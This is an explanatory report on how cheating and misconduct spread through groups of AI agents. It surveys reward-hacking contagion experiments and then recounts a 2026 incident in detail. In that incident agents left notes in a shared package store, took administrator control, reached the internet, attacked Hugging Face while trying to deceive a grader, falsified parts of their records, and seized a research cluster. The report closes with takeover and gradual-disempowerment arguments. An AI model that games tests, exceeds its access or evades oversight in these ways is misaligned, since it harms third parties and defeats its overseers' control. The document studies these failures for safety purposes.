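Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before a person joins. All 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, only one person riots. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two are almost identical. Removing one member works best against this kind of spread, in which each person joins only if everyone before them has, but chance often stops such spread anyway. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city where thresholds were spread evenly, about half of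 them would produce no rioters or only one.

Copies of one AI model may have nearly the same threshold. If all ten agents had a threshold of 1, none would cheat first, but a single cheat from outside would set off all ten at once. Removing one of them would not stop the other nine. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an example of how similarly copies can behave. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and run on different models.

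Grouping agents differently can change their collective results even when their individual choices hardly change. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, and every agent's prompt contained a number. Two arrangements used the same set of prompts, but one gave all nine members of a group the same number and the other gave them different numbers. Agents running the model Sol requested option A almost equally often in both, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Yet the groups with a common number completed an average of 5.12 jobs, while the mixed groups completed 7.25.

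### Copying a cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured something close to thresholds in AI agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions told them not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test anyway.

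When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence, given only to the teams, which said that a submission would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it, so deleting the sentence could have prevented most of these first cheats.

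In one experiment Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | Cheated with none in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In Granovetter's terms, most of these agents had a threshold of 0 or 1, meaning they would cheat unprompted or after one other agent did. If ten agents decided independently at the rates in the first column, two or more would start cheating unprompted in 97% of Luna teams, 53% of Terra teams and 23% of GPT-4.1 teams. Stopping one of them in advance would still leave another for the rest to copy. In 39% of GPT-4.1 teams, exactly one agent would start, and stopping it in time would keep the others from following.

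Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. A team of such agents would need no protection from a cheater, which is a good argument for working on the individual model. But other studies rank the models differently, so a customer cannot simply rely on one company.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. So penalising one agent does deter some others, but only because the record they see mentions the penalty.

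Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and both are probably right. The first is that agents see an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The second is that the cheat shows them a method that works, which they still know after a cheat is rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, but none of the 17 experiments deleted them or removed the cheater.

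A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. When a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% for one already marked as accepted.

One result supports ending runs, because most of the cheating habit disappeared with the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

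Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for agents without one.

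About 21 agents in each network (11%) cheated early on, but only six could see the planted cheater, so most of the early cheating must have started elsewhere. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty, which suggests that those failures prompted the cheating. Removing the planted cheater would probably have left much of the problem in place, whereas correcting the test would have removed the reason to cheat. The spread also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

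Agents could not complete these tasks honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore can't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work, where most tests are presumably correct. Outside such experiments, agents on the message board at OpenAI used exploits that others had posted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

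### After the first cheater has gone

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, came closer to testing what happens when the misaligned system is removed. They used reinforcement learning to produce small models that cheated on programming tasks. An agent running a different model then worked with a cheating model's code as a reference, a new agent worked from that agent's code, and so on down a chain. The cheating model took part only in the first step.

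On the full set of tasks, cheats gradually became a smaller share of the solutions as honest ones accumulated. On tasks that a model could solve honestly no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the cheater had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased, and comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive as the code was copied.

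A short calculation shows why cheating can spread in some groups of agents and shrink in others. Let *x* be the share of cheats among the passing solutions that agents pass on, and let each agent see *k* of these solutions. While *x* is small, the chance that an agent sees a cheat is about *kx*. Suppose an agent that sees one cheats with probability *θ*, and agents otherwise solve the task honestly with probability *u*. Each attempt then yields about *kxθ* cheats and *u* honest solutions, so the next share of cheats is about *x* multiplied by *kθ*/*u*. Suppose each agent sees five solutions and has a one in ten chance of cheating after seeing a cheat. If agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, the multiplier is 0.625, and a 1% share of cheats would shrink to about 0.6%. If they solve 25% honestly, the multiplier is 2, and the share would double.

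If the multiplier is below 1, removing the source is enough because the remaining copies die out, but if it is above 1, they can keep multiplying without the source. Easier tasks, fewer shared examples, or training that makes models less willing to copy would lower the multiplier. A separate agent that checks each solution can also bring it below 1, although even the strictest checkers that Hu and colleagues tried rejected some genuine solutions.

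Copying also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52 to 85% of its submissions, depending on the number of references, while GPT-5.5 copied it in fewer than 1%. A low rate can mean that a model refuses to cheat or that it fails to work out how. Hu and colleagues had also taught their source models about the loopholes before rewarding them for passing, so the chains show what can happen after a model starts cheating but give little evidence of how often models start.

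### When each agent leaves safety to the others

A team can also do harm without any agent cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

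No program could meet both the sepsis-detection goal and the cost goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of those and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 across all 100 patients. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's conduct from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on another task.

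Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which is familiar from human organisations. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to run the whole program on real data, so they found fewer of the patients it would miss. When they did find the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Differences in testing the program, finding the problem and fixing it accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but for much less on the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

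Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Reviewing each agent's work did not close the gap, whether the reviewer was another coder, a specialist or the manager. Asking reviewers to look for safety problems made little difference. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models. Making all eight coders personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either.

The best remedy was to make one coder responsible, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Together these measures brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task they did the same for every model except Opus 4.6, where they closed only part of the gap. The specification alone had a modest effect on the sepsis task, where it seems to have made the coders' decisions more cautious without leading them to test more.

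No single agent in these teams was at fault, and replacing a coder would have put another copy of the same model in the same narrow role. Appointing a safety lead added a decision point that the team had lacked.

However, the study measures safety by how far a team departs from the trade-off that a single agent chose, and a hospital might want a different trade-off. A hospital would presumably also test such a program before using it, and could catch what the coders had missed. All the models were Claude models, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts what each agent had tested or ignored.

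### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Unlike the coders in those teams, who shared a client, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different person but drew on the same resource. The study compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everybody, in four simulated settings: a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a shared program, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

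The coordinator did better in all four cases. Agents running Claude Opus 5 and sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator running the same model. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size, which suggests that no agent had been taking responsibility for setting priorities.

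In the group orders, one user made a particular request, such as only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had reached its working context by the time it ordered in only 47 to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases to see what would help, which provides a rare comparison between a fresh start and a change of setting. With Opus 5, rerunning a failed case unchanged met the request 45.5% of the time. Letting only one lead agent place the order was hardly better, at 47.4%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%.

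A restart can succeed by luck when failure is partly random, but it leaves the next group just as likely to fail. Which change worked also depended on the setting. A lead helped with the computing budget but not with the orders. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did worse when they could message each other directly than when they had only the calendar and shared patient notes. Giving every clinic agent a set of instructions, including a rule against putting off urgent patients, raised the team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

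Merging all the agents into one coordinator would make the system easier to stop, but any fault in the coordinator would affect every user. People with competing interests may not accept a shared agent, and where their agents meet online there may be nobody to appoint a leader. The simulated users also never stepped in when an order went wrong, though real users might have. Most of these failures were poor coordination, so they are weaker evidence than Vaid's about how misconduct spreads.

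### Conventions and the minorities that overturn them

Once a practice is widespread, it no longer depends on whoever began it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli observed this in groups of 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; journal version 2025). At each step, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and did not know that it belonged to a group. Even so, every group settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds of many pairings each.

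The groups favoured some letters over others even when the individual agents did not. With Llama 3.1 and a choice between Q and M, agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second, consistent with no preference, but 56.3% in their third. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this, which would not appear in a test of one agent with an empty memory, accumulated until the groups usually settled on M.

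Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. The share needed to overturn a settled convention ranged from 2% (one of 48 Llama 3 agents) to 67% (16 of 24 Llama 2 agents), depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Experiments with people had suggested about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any of these added agents.

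Where one committed agent is enough to overturn the convention, stopping it early would preserve the convention. The experiments did not test what happens if that agent leaves after the convention changes, but the old letter would probably not return, because the other agents would by then remember only the new one. Where it takes 16 agents, stopping one matters only if the group is right at the tipping point. Group size may also matter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that its influence is non-linear and differs between models.

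Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its well-known ending. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that a memorised ending would not explain why committed minorities could overturn a letter the group had settled on, or why some groups dropped one unprompted. That seems right, but the game is still not much like a workplace. The models are now old, the pairs met at random, and neither letter was better than the other. A rule against cheating differs from a choice of letter because training can give a model a reason to follow the rule whatever other agents do, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in all 84 of Vaid's cases.

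## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI developed shared practices outside any planned experiment. Agents that should have been working separately began leaving notes for each other in May, and in July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff stepped in several times, first by patching software and only later by switching off the evaluation and the model. What happened after each step is the best evidence so far of what different ways of stopping AI systems achieve.

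Two reports published on 26 August describe the events. OpenAI's technical report covers what the agents did from the spring onwards and how the company responded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents wrote and how they reasoned during one week in July. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation.

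### Notes in a shared store

OpenAI trains and tests its agents on isolated virtual computers. Many of these had no internet access, but the agents could install software from an internal store of packages. The agents all shared one login to this store, and they could write to it as well as read from it.

On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround without success, and happened to leave a file in the store. Four days later another agent, which needed a different missing file, reasoned that some other agent might have a copy and left a note in the store asking for it. From 13 May other agents found notes like this one and began to write their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information that other agents had posted.

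Training then strengthened some of this behaviour. An internal research model, never intended for release, carried out most of the later attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate. The company reviewed the model's reasoning from one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Attempts to get around the limits of the environment had also become more common, and some had earned rewards. OpenAI believes the communication developed from training with an official teamwork tool, where cooperating with other agents earns rewards.

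In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The board stayed in use. On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the store. An alert came the next day, and staff let the evaluation continue. According to OpenAI, the responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and recognised that the agents were using the store as a message board.

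The agents used the store so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. This time the responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and built a new store, which also erased the board. But the people leading the response did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July.

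### A new board within two days

METR found that agents set up two new boards on 8 July, about five hours apart. The agent that started the second board did not know about the first. The second was much busier, and within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. OpenAI points out that it had trained these agents' model while the original board and internet access were available.

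The model may have learned the habit of leaving notes in training, in which case erasing the messages left the habit in its weights. Or perhaps any capable agent with an impossible task and a shared place to write will eventually think of leaving a note, as the agents in May did without an earlier board to learn from. Testing a model from before May in the rebuilt store would help distinguish these explanations. Under either one, ending the founder's run would probably have made little difference, since another agent had already started a board that day.

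Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. In ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The evaluation's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of all the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to reach the board.

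Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the correct flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these and passed. However, some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the belief spread on the board, and agents spent the following days trying to pass the check by deception. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

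This complicates the usual account of reward hacking, because exploiting the flaw in the scoring would have ended the matter on the first night. The agents kept going because of a mistaken belief about the scoring, which newcomers picked up from the board.

### How hundreds of agents joined in

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. It also estimates that about 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model, while the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells.

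About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. It had a much larger reasoning budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The new agent divided the problem of deceiving the grader into projects and assigned agents to them. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

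Other practices spread without anyone assigning them. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. The next day a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main board had become too crowded to read. Others set up their own, at least one by copying the pattern of an existing mailbox. The agents also developed rules about who could change shared files and who could veto a plan, though they did not always follow them.

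Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Certain experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so the successor had other agents recruit volunteers that had little budget left. One agent with a large budget hesitated but agreed after others urged it, reasoning that it had probably already failed. Some agents were cheating on behalf of others, so training agents not to cheat for their own score might miss part of this behaviour.

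The attack grew out of the same projects. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning it extracted data from a Hugging Face server. After another agent repeated this and posted the method, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% of those joined, although some may have taken part only briefly.

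These percentages cover only agents that were already using the board, which were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. They don't mean that nine in ten copies of the model would attack a company given the chance. But agents that joined the group rarely stayed out of the attack, which fits the experiments on how cheating spreads.

METR also had an AI model classify why 100 agents had joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The model found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 had an assignment or were following a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

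A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for permission. A third agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the email was never sent. So the group could also restrain an agent, at least occasionally. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

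### What each intervention stopped

The table sets out what people did at each stage, according to OpenAI and METR.

| Date | Decision | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed the board and the internet access | Nothing | The board and the unauthorised access |
| 27 June | Staff advised that the run need not stop | Nothing | The run and the agents' control of the store |
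| 5–6 July | Staff rebuilt the store and cancelled credentials | The first board and one route to control of the store | The model, the impossible tasks and the shared store |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out | The intrusion at Hugging Face | Activity against OpenAI's own systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI ended the runs, blocked the evaluation and closed the board | The evaluation and the agents' use of the store | Other work with the same model |
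| 23–25 July | OpenAI shut down the model, locked away its weights and stopped training it | Nearly all use of the model and its derivatives | One overlooked version, until 29 July |

The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed a real weakness, so agents needed a different method to regain control of the store. But staff had treated the incident as a break-in and fixed what the intruders had broken. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood even the later attack mainly as a security issue, and only afterwards as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

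Hugging Face could protect itself by shutting the agents out, without knowing whose they were or why they had come, but it could not stop them from working elsewhere. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned again to OpenAI's internal network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster, according to OpenAI's summary of the incident.

The incident's clearest case of harm outlasting the system that began it came on 19 July, when agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had trained this model differently in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour. Withdrawing the original research model on 18 July would therefore have left the material in place for another model to use.

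OpenAI's response over the next few days went further than any before it. Staff disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and removed the store from the research environment. They also stopped models derived from the research model. The version they found on 29 July had been overlooked for six days, even though the whole company was by then looking for such things.

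### After the coordinators had gone

The best evidence that stopping agents works comes from an apparently unplanned event. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. METR does not know why, but because the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline, it suspects an outside process ended them. All eleven agents it had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning, and activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply.

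This could mean that the group depended on its leaders, but hundreds of ordinary members may have mattered more. The attack had also revealed nothing useful about the grader, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. The successor, which had done more to coordinate the earlier projects than the attack, had apparently lost interest before its own run ended.

The remaining agents also continued to do harm after activity fell. According to OpenAI's timeline, they collected more Hugging Face credentials during 12 July and downloaded private source code shortly after midnight on the 13th, almost a day after the coordinators had stopped. On the 13th another agent replaced the coordinators, taking a leading role in the smaller group's continuing attack and in a renewed effort to take over OpenAI's store.

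Later that day the board became much quieter. METR sorted most of the messages by type, and fewer than 1% of those date from after 13 July, compared with about 12% of the files. But some practices survived. On 13 July agents had begun to digitally sign important messages because one of them had accidentally impersonated another. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice. Ending the earlier runs did not remove what those agents had written, and later agents learned from it.

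### Could somebody have halted it?

People at OpenAI had at least three chances to halt the activity before the attack. They could have acted on the observations in late May, stopped the run on 27 June, or delayed restarting the evaluations on 7 July. The incident is therefore a poor example of a harm that nobody had a chance to stop. These chances seem obvious only partly because of hindsight, since the responders on 27 June already knew that the agents were using the store to communicate.

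OpenAI's report does not explain why they judged that the run could continue. They may have seen so many agents test the limits of their environment that this looked ordinary, which would be normalisation of deviance. One team had seen the board in May and another in June, but the people who decided how to respond in July did not know about it.

It is less clear what a different decision would have achieved. The staff could have stopped the run on 27 June, repaired the store and restarted a few days later, but they did roughly that a week afterwards, and the agents had a new board within two days of the rebuild. Stopping on 27 June would have prevented the attack only if the stop had lasted until somebody understood what the agents had learned, or had led to changes in the tasks or the model.

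Stopping in late May might have achieved more, because it could have prevented at least some of the training that rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI was training several new research models in May and June, including the one behind the attack. But someone would have had to see a few notes in a software store as a reason to interrupt expensive training, and the notes would have seemed much less alarming then than they do now.

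### Better instructions and OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its customers get because it wanted to measure what the models could do. After the incident, it tested how often agents tried to compromise systems outside their task when they had the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product. In preliminary experiments, the rate could drop to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

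This is strong evidence for working on the individual system and its instructions. A hundredfold reduction would have cut the 700 attackers to seven. One agent's discovery was enough to set off the attack, so seven could still cause serious harm, but far fewer agents would have been willing to repeat and extend what they found. The figure is probably a best case, because OpenAI says only that the rate "can" drop this far, and the instructions may not work as well on an agent that has already spent days reading other agents' messages.

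OpenAI's plan covers more than the model. The company has tightened the limits on what its agents can reach and now monitors their reasoning during training and evaluation. It also wants to train its models to be more resistant to messages from unverified sources, and to reward agents that identify a broken task or stop safely. It has set thresholds for intervening when misconduct appears during training.

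One change directly addresses the decision of 27 June. When a monitor raises a serious alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, they could let a run continue unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

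OpenAI treated the problem as wider than the one model it had withdrawn. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI paused training of Astra, its next model, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. By November the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. These measures apply only to OpenAI, which expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

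### What the outside investigators could check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This period excluded the first notes in May, the training that may have encouraged them, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also excluded the company's handling of the incident, so everything known about what staff saw and decided comes from OpenAI.

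OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was redacted. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions.

Within its limits, the evidence was fairly complete. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. But many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR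 did not catch them lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of the record of what they did. The examples METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but a more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. The broad sequence of events is well established because the messages, transcripts and Hugging Face's own account support each other, but the finer claims about motives and influence are less certain.

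### A warning or a failure of engineering?

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The three were partly linked, since impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for help and the messages helped them persist. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company disclosed six more incidents of similar misconduct in September. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that, according to Australia's prime minister, an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal on 18 June, before the second board existed.

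Many critics nevertheless attribute the incident to ordinary carelessness. Ortutay cites industry critics who blame such incidents on security lapses at the companies. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers the incident a problem of systems more than of alignment. He objects to retellings that treat the agents as people and would prefer accounts closer to an air crash report. Before either investigation appeared, experts consulted by Fortune (2026) also thought the incident was far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about.

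Much supports this reading. The agents needed a shared store that they could write to, and OpenAI could have removed it in May. METR could not tell how much the agents' elaborate coordination helped them and how much it distracted them. The agents never found the general method of deceiving the grader that they were looking for. But a systems problem is still a reason to look beyond the individual agent. OpenAI's first attempt at an engineering solution failed because the people making it did not know what the agents had been using the store for.

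Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, takes a much darker view. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra compared the incident with the cheating that developers had documented six months earlier, which typically involved one agent editing a test or finding an answer. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. Another jump of this size might lead agents to stay hidden inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and interfere with the systems meant to detect them, while the company gave those newer models more of its work.

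That is a forecast, and the estimate of more than half the distance is an impression that nobody can measure. These agents mostly tried to deceive an automated grader, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. But on 19 July a different model used what earlier agents had left behind in a store that OpenAI has since removed, which is a small version of one step Cotra describes.

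## How people could lose influence without any AI seizing it

In Cotra's forecast, AI agents would take power by hiding from the people who run them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence just as permanently without any AI system trying to take it. Companies, governments and individuals would keep replacing people with AI wherever it did a job better or more cheaply, until the institutions people depend on no longer needed them. The argument has six claims. In these claims, an "aligned" economy or government is one that broadly gives people what they want.

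1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate acts such as voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both of these protections weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
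4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence each other, so a loss in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If several of them drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the most original and the hardest to check. Nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without human work, so it is hard to tell how much their good treatment of people depends on needing that work. Retired people are a partial test. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But they live among workers who expect to retire too, and whose taxes pay for pensions.

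### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages, and they pay for it with wages of their own. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. If AI can do both, people lose their wages, and with them most of their influence as customers. Strikes also lose their force once employers can use AI instead.

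Besides competition between firms, labour costs and expectations about AI could also lead employers to replace people with AI systems. An employer has to pay a minimum wage and social contributions for a person but nothing comparable for an AI system. A student who thinks AI will soon do accountancy has less reason to study it, and a firm has less reason to train accountants. The country then ends up with fewer accountants and needs the AI more.

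Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through investments or state payments, but have less and less influence over the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

Their account of culture treats ideas and customs as competing to spread, some by helping people and others by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, a custom that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create ideas, pass them on and respond to them without people. An early example of a pattern spreading between AI models is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users and journalists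 wrote about it, their articles became training data, and other companies' models can now slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and companies usually train their products not to imitate it, so the example doesn't show that people can't control such patterns.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their populations. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that harms too many people risks a revolt. AI could generate the tax revenue and do the policing. States that live on oil revenue suggest what might follow, because they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and be less responsive to everybody else. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, but it was already one, and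 most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

The three losses can make each other worse. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government depends on the companies for revenue, and people depend on the government. When the companies lobby for looser rules, voters who object have no labour or taxes to withhold. AI-made news and entertainment may also have persuaded many voters that the arrangement is good. The payments solve the economic problem by making people rely more on the state staying aligned with their interests. Giving voters more direct power would have a similar drawback, because the government would be more exposed to whatever AI-made culture led them to want.

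Kulveit and colleagues point out that connections between these systems do not inherently favour people. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to sway politicians and public opinion. The example can also support a more hopeful conclusion, since many governments eventually restricted smoking, though by then the delay had caused a great many deaths.

### Collapse after a trigger

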